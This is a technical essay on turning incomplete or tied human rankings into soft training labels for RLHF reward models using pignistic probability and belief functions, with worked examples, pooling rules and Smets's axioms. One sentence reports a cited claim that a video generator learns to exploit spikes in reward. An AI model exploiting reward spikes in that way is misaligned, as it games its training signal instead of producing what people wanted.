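# Pignistic probability and incomplete human rankings in reward modelling

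## Reward models, incomplete rankings and belief functions

A reward model learns from human comparisons to give each AI response a numerical score, which developers use to train another model. Annotators make the comparisons by reading several responses to the same prompt and recording which they prefer. They often leave gaps, for example by naming a favourite without ordering the rest, skipping a pair, or pressing a button marked "tie" or "cannot judge". An incomplete ranking orders some pairs of responses and leaves at least one pair unordered.

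Pignistic probability is one way to fill the gap. It comes from the theory of belief functions, which can assign weight to a set of possibilities as a whole, and it turns that weight into ordinary probabilities by dividing it equally among the set's members. Philippe Smets coined the term from the Latin *pignus*, a bet, because it is the probability a person acts on when they have to decide, however vague their beliefs. No published work appears to train a reward model on pignistic probabilities taken from incomplete rankings, so much of the case for and against the idea is inferred from voting theory, ranking statistics and machine learning with imprecise labels.

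### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to human preferences, and finally train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response.

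Annotators supply choices and not numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that response A beats response B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the dataset. Because the probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, adding a constant to every score leaves them unchanged. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, fixes this constant by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations average zero.

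The label need not be a definite winner. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wrote the loss so that it accepts a soft label, a probability μ that A is the better of the two:

loss = −μ log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − μ) log σ(r_B − r_A).

For one pair in isolation, this loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = μ, so the optimal reward difference is log(μ / (1 − μ)). The optimal rewards are therefore equal for a label of 0.5 and differ by about 0.62 for a label of 0.65. For a label of 1, there is no finite optimum because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only other data or regularisation limits the gap.

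For more than two responses, the Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to a full ranking:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = ∏ exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_(i+1)) + … + exp(r_K)), with i running from 1 to K − 1.

The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best among all K responses, then of the best among those that remain, and so on. When K = 2, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Many pipelines nonetheless break rankings into pairs. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a full ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The team kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, object that splitting discards the ranking's structure and so uses the data less efficiently.

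### Where rankings stop short

Some ballots are incomplete by design. Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), picked one preferred response out of four. That choice orders three of the six pairs and leaves the three pairs among the other responses unordered. Six full rankings are consistent with it, and each is a completion of the ballot.

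Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, point out that annotators can give top-k lists, single favourites and other partial rankings, and that most alignment methods reduce all of these to pairs. They propose fitting the list directly. This is simple under Plackett–Luce, where the product stops after the first k choices and the unlisted responses appear only in the denominators, as options the annotator passed over. The shortened product equals the total probability of all full rankings that begin with the list, so there is no need to assume an order for the unlisted responses.

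When users compare only two responses, an incomplete ballot is one with no winner. Such ballots are common in arenas, public sites where users compare answers from two unnamed models. In the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so over a third had no winner. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, and 21.1% among pairs with nearly even records. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) argues that such votes need not mean the two models are equally good.

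How much of this is recorded depends on the annotation interface. A rating scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, and Lambert notes that it rules out ties. By contrast, the annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had one button for "tie" and another for "both bad / cannot judge". The second button covers both pairs of wrong answers and items that nobody could judge reliably, so the data do not distinguish between them.

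Developers usually discard incomplete rankings. OpenAI's labelers could skip unclear inputs and were encouraged to mark ties, but the team dropped the ties before training the reward model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave three to five annotators per sample six grades of preference, with no tie, plus the option "Neither response is valid". A single vote for that option removes the whole sample. For the remaining samples, the team averages the three scores that agree most, rounds to the nearest integer, and excludes any sample that rounds to zero from reward model training. If two annotators slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other, the average is a third of a point, so the sample is excluded even though every annotator chose a response.

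*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) treats ties more carefully but still discards them. Huang, Zong and colleagues record each vote as a preference for one response, a preference for the other, or a tie. They estimate how reliable each annotator is, and from that the most probable true label for each comparison. If that label is a tie, they drop the comparison from the training set, because their training objective, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs a strict preference. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. The remaining comparisons get more weight the more their annotators agree, but tie votes do not enter that calculation. With equally reliable annotators, a five-to-two vote carries the same weight whether or not three other people voted for a tie,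 as long as the estimated label is not a tie.

Discarding ties can remove most of a dataset. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) began with 3,600 comparisons and had 1,220 left afterwards, though a fixed hierarchy of rules, not a person, decided which response was better.

Some researchers keep the ties. The oldest method is to label a tie 0.5, as Christiano and colleagues did when a person marked two clips as equally good. They excluded pairs that the person could not compare. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) treats a tie as a third outcome, using Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of Bradley–Terry. A parameter θ ≥ 1 lowers the probability that A clearly wins to exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B)), and the probability that neither side wins goes to the tie. *SoliReward* (2025), which presents a method for video reward models, also trains on ties.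 It argues that training only on wins and losses keeps widening the gaps between rewards, and that the video generator then learns to exploit the resulting spikes in reward.

It is unclear how much the choice matters in practice. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to train models that predict how an environment will change, excludes ties by default but also tested including them with a label of 0.5. On the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties cut the baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised RENEW's from 0.078 to 0.085, and most differences across the experiment fell within the confidence intervals. The labels came from a program that reported a tie only when two predictions had identical error, so 0.5 was correct by construction. That label may not be correct when a person could not decide.

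### Belief functions on one pair

Belief functions can represent an undecided ballot separately from a vote for either response. They start from a frame, which is a list of mutually exclusive outcomes. For one pair of responses, the frame can have two members, "A better" and "B better". Using this frame assumes that a strict preference exists, whether or not the annotator revealed it.

A mass function m places non-negative weights, summing to one, on sets of outcomes instead of single outcomes. The frame for a pair has three non-empty subsets: "A better" alone, "B better" alone, and the set containing both, or "either". An annotator who picks A puts mass 1 on "A better". One who leaves the pair unranked puts mass 1 on "either", which is weaker than giving each order a probability of one half because it leaves both probabilities unspecified. Mass can also be split between sets. *An Enriched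 Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) describes a voter who hesitates between two candidates but leans towards the first, and gives that voter mass 0.5 on the first candidate and 0.5 on the set of both.

The remaining definitions, which Surugue and Destercke state for elections, follow from the masses:

- The lower probability of an event is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside it, the mass that must support the event. The belief function is the rule that assigns these lower probabilities.
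- The upper probability is the total mass on sets that overlap the event at all, the mass that could support it.
- The credal set contains every probability distribution that keeps each event between its lower and upper probability.
- The pignistic probability of an outcome x is the sum of m(S) / |S| over all sets S that contain x, where |S| is the number of outcomes in S.

The leaning voter's first candidate has a lower probability of 0.5 and an upper probability of 1. Its pignistic probability is 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75. With only two outcomes, the pignistic probability is always the midpoint of the interval, because half of the undecided mass goes to each outcome.

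### Ten annotators

Suppose ten annotators see responses A and B. Five prefer A, two prefer B and three leave the pair unranked. A dataset like Community Alignment could produce this pattern even if no annotator was undecided, because A and B may be two of the four candidates and the three may have picked one of the others. Averaging the ten mass functions gives 0.5 on "A better", 0.2 on "B better" and 0.3 on "either". The lower probability of "A better" is 0.5, the share that would favour A if all three annotators who left the pair unranked chose B when pressed. The upper probability is 0.8, the share if all three chose A.

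Each way of treating the three ballots gives the Bradley–Terry loss a different target:

| Treatment of the three unranked ballots | Label for "A better" | Fitted difference r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| Count all three for B | 0.50 | 0 |
| Split them equally (pignistic) | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Leave them out | 5/7, about 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Count all three for A | 0.80 | 1.39 |

Leaving the ballots out also yields a number inside the interval, the same one that would result if the three silent ballots split in the same five-to-two ratio as the others. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compared three of these treatments on arena votes: dropping ties, counting them as half a vote each way, and counting them all against one side. Including the ties lowered the estimated margins at the lower end, and the study concludes that discarding them overstates how easily an evaluation can tell two models apart.

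The gaps in the last column grow when a language model is trained on the rewards. RLHF normally penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of producing A over B by exp((r_A − r_B) / β). With β = 0.5, that factor is 1 for the first row of the table, about 3.4 for the pignistic label, 6.25 when the ballots are left out and 16 for the last row. Smaller values of β widen the differences further, and OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT.

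One position is to train the reward model on the pignistic probability, 0.65, on the ground that a training target is a kind of decision and a decision needs a single probability. Another is to keep the full credal set, the whole interval from 0.5 to 0.8, so that the learned rewards still reflect how little the three silent annotators revealed. The third is to fit only the comparisons that annotators made, here five votes to two, and to supply no label for the three who were silent.

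## How incomplete ballots become a belief function

With only two responses, converting a ballot into masses is almost automatic, because the annotator picked A, B or neither. With three or more, the modeller has to decide which outcomes the masses should describe. Surugue and Destercke make this choice for plurality elections, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins.

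### From a partial order to a set of election scores

Plurality voting counts only each voter's top candidate. Surugue and Destercke therefore replace an incomplete ranking with its maximal candidates, those that no other candidate beats in the comparisons the voter stated. These are exactly the candidates that come first in at least one completion of the ranking. The voter's mass function puts mass 1 on that set.

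In the paper's example, one voter ranks the candidates b–c–a and another ranks them c–a–b. A third says only that a beats c. Three full rankings fit this: a–c–b, b–a–c and a–b–c. Candidate c never comes first in them, so this voter's mass goes to the set {a, b}.

To get an election result, Surugue and Destercke assume that the voters are independent and multiply their masses. If voter i puts mass m_i(E_i) on the set E_i, the combination E₁ × … × E_n gets the product of those masses. Here every factor is 1, so all the mass falls on a set of two possible scores for (a, b, c), which are (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Candidate a wins the first by alphabetical tie-breaking, and b wins the second, so the lower probability that a wins is 0 and the upper is 1.

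The hesitant voter from the previous section, with mass 0.5 on {a} and 0.5 on {a, b}, gives a less extreme result. If the other two voters are certain to choose b and c, the joint mass is 0.5 on the score (1, 1, 1) alone and 0.5 on the set of both scores. Candidate a wins exactly when the hesitant voter votes for a, so both events have the same interval, from 0.5 to 1, and the same pignistic probability, 0.75. The modeller chose 0.5 to represent her phrase "higher chances", but 0.3 or 0.7 would fit her words as well.

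Splitting the mass this way can preserve a good deal of information. Surugue and Destercke imagine a poll of 100 people on five candidates arranged from left to right, with scores of 10, 30, 10, 30 and 20. If each person might switch to a neighbouring candidate, and the model doesn't specify how likely that is, the first candidate could score anywhere from 0 to 40 and the middle one anywhere from 0 to 70. Surugue and Destercke suggest keeping part of each voter's mass on the stated choice and moving only the rest to the set that includes its neighbours.

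Reward models need more than the top of the ranking. A voter who says only that a beats c and a voter who adds that b beats c both end up with {a, b} as the possible winners, so the second comparison is lost. Putting the mass on sets of full rankings would preserve it, but four responses already have 24 rankings and about 16.8 million sets of rankings. *Evidential reasoning in large partially ordered sets* makes such frames manageable by arranging the outcomes in a lattice, a kind of partial order, and working only with intervals between two of its elements. *Modelling and predicting partial orders from pairwise belief functions* uses a separate frame for each pair, which requires less computation, and treats a partial order as a complete answer rather than part of a hidden full ranking.

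### Comparisons that masses cannot capture

Suppose a voter says only that she is more likely to choose a than b. Taken literally, this allows every probability distribution with p(a) ≥ p(b). Surugue and Destercke use this case to show that some natural judgements need a general credal set, one that no mass function generates.

With one voter and two candidates, the statement p(a) ≥ p(b) means that p(a) lies between 0.5 and 1, and the hesitant voter's masses produce exactly that interval. The difficulty appears with a third candidate, c. The only bound the statement then places on any single event is that b's probability cannot exceed 0.5. The belief function with the same bounds puts mass 0.5 on {a, c} and 0.5 on all three candidates. It allows p(a) = 0 with p(b) = p(c) = 0.5, which contradicts what the voter said.

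Combining voters causes a similar loss. If two independent voters both lean towards a over b, a tie must be at least as probable as two votes for b. But multiplying two copies of the hesitant voter's mass function gives a belief function that also permits a probability of 0.75 that both vote for a, 0 that they tie and 0.25 that both vote for b. A belief function can therefore represent an annotator's "slightly better" on a single pair, but not always on a larger frame.

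Another approach is to search for one belief function that roughly fits the comparisons. Ennaceur, Elouedi and Lefevre, in *Introducing Incomparability in Modeling Qualitative Belief Functions*, extend a method that turns "a is more likely than b" into the constraint that the lower probability of a exceeds that of b by at least ε, a small gap that the expert chooses. An optimiser then picks the least informative belief function that meets all the constraints. With two outcomes, a gap of 0.01 and the uncertainty measure from their worked example, the solution assigns mass of about 0.255 to a, 0.245 to b and 0.5 to the set {a, b}. The probability of a can then be as low as 0.255, so the belief function no longer implies that a is more likely than b. The pignistic probability of a is 0.505, which depends mainly on the choice of ε.

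### Pooling the annotators

Surugue and Destercke multiply masses to get the distribution of scores. For the ten annotators, that gives mass 1 on a set of four scores, from 5–5 to 8–2. A reward model instead needs the chance that an annotator prefers A. Averaging the mass functions, as in the previous section, serves that purpose and keeps the disagreement visible as mass on both sides.

Averaging is also close to what reward modelling already does. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a standard pipeline in which each annotator has their own utilities, but developers fit a single reward function to the pooled preferences.

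The classic rules for combining belief functions start from a different idea. They treat sources as witnesses to one truth and look for what the testimonies have in common. The conjunctive rule takes one set from each source, multiplies their masses and gives the product to the intersection of the sets:

m(X) = Σ ∏ m_s(Y_s), summed over all choices of sets with Y₁ ∩ … ∩ Y_S = X.

If the sets have nothing in common, the product goes to the empty set. "A better" and "B better" do not overlap, so combining the ten annotators' votes puts all the mass on the empty set, as would combining just one certain vote from each side. Dempster's rule, the older version, removes the conflict by dividing the other masses by 1 − m(∅). That divisor is zero here, so there is no pignistic probability and no label to train on. *Une mesure d'expertise pour le crowdsourcing* (2017) represents crowd workers' imprecise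 answers as mass functions and interprets the mass on the empty set as the inconsistency of the combined answers.

Adding some doubt to each vote makes the rule usable, but it still produces an extreme result. Suppose each of the seven annotators who chose puts 0.8 on their choice and 0.2 on "either". About 96% of the combined mass still goes to the empty set. After normalisation, the pignistic probability that A is better is 0.992, and the fitted reward gap is about 4.8. Averaging the same ballots gives a probability of 0.62 and a gap of about 0.5. The more extreme result makes sense if one response really is better and the annotators are independent, fallible judges of which one it is, but if two of them have different tastes, it erases their preference.

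Even the size of the conflict is hard to interpret. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, points out that the conjunctive rule can produce conflict between a mass function and a copy of itself. If a mass function puts 0.9 on one outcome and 0.1 on another, combining it with its copy puts 0.18 on the empty set, and this figure approaches 1 as more copies are added. Martin also recalls an example by Lotfi Zadeh in which one expert gives 0.9 to the first of three hypotheses, another gives 0.9 to the second, and both give 0.1 to the third. Dempster's rule makes the third hypothesis certain, although both experts thought it unlikely.

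Averaging, however, can let a confident outlier outweigh a hesitant majority. In *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources*, Zhou, Martin and Pan (2018) combined five sources that each put between 0.11 and 0.16 on one outcome with a sixth that put 0.95 on another. Averaging gave 0.158 to the sixth source's outcome and 0.113 to the majority's, while their own rule gave 0.090 and 0.364. Their rule first combines the sources that support the same set, then scales each group's mass in proportion to its share of the sources, and then combines the groups. Whether the majority should prevail depends on why the sixth source disagrees, and Zhou and colleagues assume that it is unreliable. They acknowledge that the rule would fail if the same fault affected most of the sources.

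These rules give very different results for the ten annotators:

| Pooling rule | A better | B better | Either | Empty set | Pignistic label for A | Assumption about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 | Reliable, but may be dependent |
| Conjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None | All reliable and independent |
| Disjunctive (unions instead of intersections) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | At least one reliable |
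| Zhou and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.77 | Most reliable, all independent |

The rules also treat blank ballots differently. An annotator who puts all their mass on "either" has no effect on the result under the conjunctive rule or the one by Zhou and colleagues, but pulls the label towards 0.5 under averaging. The pignistic figure of 0.65 therefore depends on averaging the ballots as well as on splitting the "either" mass equally. Martin doubts that any one rule is best and recommends choosing based on the assumptions one is prepared to make. If the label is supposed to estimate how often annotators prefer A, averaging is the natural choice.

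### Combining whole rankings

Zhang, Bouadi and Martin (2017) continued the process to a collective ranking in *Preference fusion and Condorcet's Paradox under uncertainty*. Their frame for each pair has four members: the first alternative is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each person gives all four a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the degrees need not sum to 1. Each degree becomes a separate mass function, so each person supplies four per pair. For example, a degree of 0.8 for "the first is better" becomes a mass function with 0.8 on that relation and 0.2 on the whole frame.

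Zhang and colleagues compare two orders for combining the mass functions. Strategy A, which comes from earlier work, averages each person's four mass functions and then combines the averages across people with the conjunctive rule. Strategy B first applies the conjunctive rule across people, one relation at a time, and then averages the four results. For each pair, both strategies choose the relation with the highest pignistic probability.

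Choosing pair by pair can produce a cycle, in which 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it can arise even when every individual ranking is consistent. To break a cycle, the method finds the pair whose combined mass function is closest to certainty that the two items are incomparable, and declares that pair incomparable. It measures closeness with the Jousselme distance, which accounts for how much the sets carrying the mass overlap.

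The first experiment used three invented people and five alternatives. On the pair 1–2, the published masses match two indifferent people and one who preferred 2. Strategy A produced indifference. Strategy B produced "2 is better", by 0.238 to 0.232, because the conjunctive step favours a single strong belief. In that step, one degree of 0.9 and two of 0.3 score higher than two of 0.7 and one of 0.2.

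Both strategies also produced the cycle among 2, 3 and 4. Strategy A broke it by removing the comparison between 2 and 4, which left 2 over 3 over 4. Strategy B removed the comparison between 2 and 3, which left 3 over 4 over 2. That comparison's distance from incomparability was 0.60715, against 0.60739 for the next candidate. With ballots from the same three people, alternative 2 therefore came either first or last among the three alternatives, depending on the order of the averaging and multiplying steps.

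Zhang and colleagues prefer strategy B because it scales better. Under strategy A, the mass on the empty set approaches 1 as people are added. Recalculated from the listed degrees, it is already between 0.16 and 0.60 on the three pairs in the cycle with only three people. The paper's printed figures for those pairs are lower, but its reported distances agree with the recalculation. Strategy B avoids the empty set, but adding people can only raise the mass on a relation, up to 0.25 after the final average. With thirty people in the same two-to-one split on the pair 1–2, "1 is better", "2 is better" and "equally good" would each have a mass of almost exactly 0.25, although nobody mainly believed that 1 is better.

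A second experiment measured the running time of two algorithms on random data with 20 to 400 alternatives, averaging ten runs per test. The first algorithm repeatedly searched the finished graph for cycles and cut an edge from each. The second added comparisons one at a time, starting with those furthest from incomparability, and rejected any that would close a cycle. The second was faster when there were many nested cycles, and the first was faster when there were few nested cycles and many ties. Neither experiment tested whether the collective ranking was good. Zhang and colleagues say that their synthetic data gave them no way to measure this.

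A reward model does not need the cycle-breaking step, since numerical scores cannot form a cycle. If three pairwise labels form a cycle of equal strength, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. The representation of preferences may be more useful to developers. *A clustering model for uncertain preferences based on belief functions* reuses it to group people by their preferences. A developer could do the same before averaging, so that one label does not represent two groups with opposite tastes.

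### How much a short ballot should count

Some annotators compare one pair and others rank everything, so we need to decide how much influence each should have. In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss study rules that give each comparison a weight that depends only on how many comparisons its ballot contains. These rules choose the outcome that agrees with the greatest total weight of comparisons. The paper is about voters whose preferences are incomplete, rather than voters who have stated only some of their preferences.

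One possible principle is a restricted form of majority rule. If no voter compares a or b with anything else, and more voters put a above b than the reverse, the outcome must not put b above a. Only a constant weight per comparison satisfies this. Suppose each voter in a bare majority of n voters reports one number of comparisons, and each voter in the minority reports another. The majority prevails only if the minority's weight per comparison is less than (n + 1)/(n − 1) times the majority's. That limit approaches 1 as n grows, and the two numbers of comparisons were arbitrary, so the weight per comparison must be the same for every ballot size.

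The other principle, splitting, applies to voters who each report a single comparison, all different and mutually compatible. If they make a pact that each will report the whole collection, the outcome should not change. This requires weights inversely proportional to ballot size, which give every voter the same total. Suppose one voter puts a over b, another puts b over a, and the result is a tie. If the second voter forms a pact with k − 1 others who compared unrelated pairs, "b over a" now appears on k ballots. The result stays a tie only if "b over a" has 1/k of its former weight on each of those ballots. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that no rule in this family satisfies both principles, whether the goal is a full ranking, one winner or a fixed number of winners.

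In a preference dataset, an annotator who picks a favourite among four responses provides three pairwise comparisons, while an annotator who ranks all four provides six. If every comparison has the same weight, the second annotator has twice as much total influence as the first. To give each ballot a total weight of 1, each comparison must be weighted 1/3 on the first ballot and 1/6 on the second.

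The averaged pignistic label for a single pair favours the response with more votes. With n annotators, the label for "A better" is 0.5 + (n_A − n_B) / 2n, where n_A and n_B count the votes for each response. Each vote from the ten annotators therefore moves the label by 0.05, however many other pairs that person ranked. Annotators can also shift the label by trading votes. If the three who left A and B unranked agreed to rank A above B in return for votes on other pairs from three of A's supporters, the label would rise from 0.65 to 0.80 even though no one had changed their mind about A and B.

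## The case for a single pignistic probability

The label of 0.65 for the ten annotators depends on dividing the undecided mass equally between the two responses. Philippe Smets defended equal division with a theory of how people's beliefs relate to their actions.

### Holding a belief and acting on it

Smets distinguished the credal level, where a person holds beliefs represented by a belief function, from the pignistic level, where the person has to act and needs a probability for each outcome. He accepted the Bayesian argument that coherent decisions require probabilities, but denied that those probabilities describe what the person believes. *The transferable belief model* (Smets and Kennes, 1994) builds a general theory of belief on this distinction.

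Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, describes a witness who says that a killer is male and whose reliability is 0.7. If the killer was equally likely to be a man or a woman before the testimony, the usual calculation gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Smets objects that the testimony supports only the 0.7. The other 0.15 would count as support only if someone had picked the killer at random from a half-male population. His belief function therefore puts 0.7 on "male" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted, although someone forced to bet would still use 0.85. The ten-annotator label similarly combines 0.5 from the people who chose A with 0.15 from splitting the three unranked ballots.

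The two levels can give different answers when new information arrives. Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, retell a story from Smets and Kennes in which a mafia boss tosses a fair coin to choose an assassin. The boss picks Mary on heads and either Peter or Paul on tails, and nobody knows how the boss chooses between the two men. The masses are 0.5 on Mary and 0.5 on the set {Peter, Paul}, so the pignistic probabilities are 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 each for Peter and Paul.

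Now suppose Peter turns out to be innocent. At the credal level, the 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} moves to Paul, which leaves him and Mary with 0.5 each. This kind of transfer gives the transferable belief model its name. Conditioning the pignistic probabilities instead gives Mary 2/3 and Paul 1/3, as if the boss had tossed a second fair coin to choose between the two men.

The same thing can happen with rankings. Suppose half the annotators rank C first, and the other half put both A and B above C without ordering A and B. If the developer removes B from the dataset, the ballots still support a label of 0.5 for A over C. But if the developer had already converted the ballots into pignistic probabilities of being the top choice, C would have 0.5 and A would have 0.25. Renormalizing these after removing B gives a label of 1/3. It is therefore safer to keep the original ballots and convert them only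 once the set of responses is final.

### Why the shares are equal

Smets first derived the transform from axioms in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (1990, online 2013). His later paper reduces the argument to three axioms and explains the main one, linearity, with another story. Two friends toss a coin, and the winner will visit you tonight. You can buy one drink, which must be coke, wine or beer. You could work out betting probabilities for each friend's choice and average them, or you could average your two belief functions and convert the result. Since both methods describe the same evening, Smets requires them to agree:

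T(α m₁ + (1 − α) m₂) = α T(m₁) + (1 − α) T(m₂)

Here T is the transform, m₁ and m₂ are the mass functions for the two friends, and α is the chance that the first friend visits. The other two axioms are anonymity, meaning that renaming the outcomes does not change their probabilities, and the rule that an impossible outcome gets probability zero.

These axioms imply equal division. Any mass function is a weighted average of simple ones that each put all their mass on one set, so by linearity we only need to know what T does to the simple ones. Suppose all the mass is on {coke, wine}. Swapping the two names leaves the mass function unchanged, so by anonymity the two drinks have the same probability. Beer is impossible and gets zero, so coke and wine get 1/2 each. In the same way, if all the mass is on a set S, each member gets 1/|S|. Averaging these cases with their weights gives the pignistic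 formula. The 1990 proof is longer because it covers any measure of belief that never falls when an event is enlarged, not just belief functions.

Smets (2005) argued that linearity is "not ad hoc but unavoidable" for anyone who accepts expected utility theory, under which people should choose the option with the best average payoff. But linearity alone does not imply equal division. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2019) points out that several rival decision rules are also weighted averages over the sets that carry mass. A cautious rule values each set by its worst outcome, an optimistic rule by its best, and the pignistic rule by the mean. In his example of four investments, all three rules choose the same one, but another investment comes second under the cautious rule, third under the pignistic rule and last under the optimistic rule.

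Smets rules out these rivals by requiring a single probability function for all decisions, and anonymity then makes the shares equal. Someone can accept linearity and still reject the requirement of a single function, and anyone who adopts Jaffray's dominance axiom must reject it.

### Dutch books

The usual argument for requiring a single probability function relies on the Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey.

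Suppose one ticket pays $1 if an annotator drawn at random from the ten really prefers A, and another pays $1 if that annotator really prefers B. A bettor who treats the lower probabilities as fair prices will sell the tickets for $0.50 and $0.20. An opponent can then buy both for $0.70 and be certain to collect $1. If the bettor uses the upper probabilities instead, the opponent can sell the bettor both tickets for $1.30 and pay out only $1. The bettor loses $0.30 either way. The pignistic prices, $0.65 and $0.35, add up to $1, which prevents this sure loss.

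But prices of $0.50 and $0.50 would also prevent a sure loss, as would $0.80 and $0.20. The Dutch-book argument therefore supports using some probability, but not 0.65 in particular. The argument matters even less in reward modelling, because the Bradley–Terry probabilities for a pair add up to one whatever the rewards are. The practical reason to choose one number is that the standard loss takes a single label for each pair.

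### Shapley values and the centre of the credal set

Denœux notes that the pignistic probability is mathematically identical to the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Each player's share is their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. In the example of the ten annotators, the players are A and B. Alone, each would earn its lower probability, 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, and together they would earn 1. A contributes 0.5 if it joins first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.65.

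The two contributions are also the ends of the credal set, so 0.65 is its midpoint. With more outcomes, the pignistic probability is the centre of gravity of the credal set's corners when each corner is weighted by the number of joining orders that lead to it. Suppose half the mass is on {A, B} and half on {A, B, C}. The pignistic probability of C is then 1/6, whereas an unweighted average of the four corners gives 1/4 and the centre of the set's area gives 2/9. Choosing the middle of the credal set is therefore too vague a rule to justify equal division.

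### From ballots to rewards

On a single pair, the pignistic transform turns a vote for A into 1, a vote for B into 0 and an unranked ballot into 0.5. Averaging the ten converted ballots gives (5 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. Averaging the masses first and then converting gives 0.5 + 0.3/2, also 0.65. The two results always match because the transform is linear, even if the developer gives some annotators more weight than others.

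The Bradley–Terry loss is also linear in the label, so a developer can store either one record labelled 0.65 or ten records labelled 1, 0 or 0.5 and averaging 0.65, and get the same average loss and gradients. If the training program already accepts soft labels, the method needs only a preprocessing step.

If d is the reward gap r_A − r_B, each unranked ballot contributes

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

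which is smallest when d = 0. Unranked ballots therefore pull the two rewards together. They cannot change which response wins on a single pair, and discarding them would only widen the gap.

For pairs, Smets's theory mostly justifies an existing practice. Christiano and colleagues already labelled ties 0.5, and the pignistic method gives the same label to pairs a person could not compare. The theory contributes more when there are three or more responses, although the labels can then depend on how the modeller lists the possible outcomes.

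### The plausibility transform

Cobb and Shenoy prefer to convert masses to probabilities with the plausibility transform instead, which Voorbraak proposed in 1989. It divides the upper probability of each single outcome by the sum of those upper probabilities. For the ten annotators, the upper probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, so the label is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. The reward gap is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47, while the pignistic label gives a gap of 0.62.

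The two transforms are compatible with different ways of pooling evidence. The pignistic transform gives the same result before or after averaging. The plausibility transform gives the same result before or after Dempster's rule, which multiplies masses and removes conflict. Suppose a second panel of ten annotators votes exactly like the first:

| Calculation | Pignistic | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
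| Average the ten ballots, then convert | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Convert each ballot, then average | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Combine the two panels by Dempster's rule, then convert | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Convert each panel, then multiply the probabilities and renormalise | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second panel doubles the reward gap from 0.47 to 0.94 under the plausibility transform. This doubling, like Dempster's rule, suits independent witnesses to a single fact, but a second panel with the same votes should not change the share of annotators who prefer A. The choice of transform makes no difference for developers who convert each ballot separately, since both transforms turn an unranked pair into 0.5, as the second row shows.

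With more outcomes, the plausibility transform can produce a probability outside the range that the masses allow. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (Giang and Shenoy, 2003, online 2012) compares the two transforms on an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are yellow or white in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, and the pignistic probability is also 1/3, but the plausibility transform gives 0.2. Similarly, if 30 annotators chose response C as the best and 60 could not decide between A and B, the plausibility transform would reduce C's share from 1/3 to 0.2.

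Cobb and Shenoy do not consider this a defect. They argue that Dempster's rule is incompatible with reading belief functions as bounds on an unknown true probability, so a transform designed for that rule need not stay within the bounds. But the share of annotators who prefer a response is an unknown probability of this kind, so the bounds matter for a label that estimates it.

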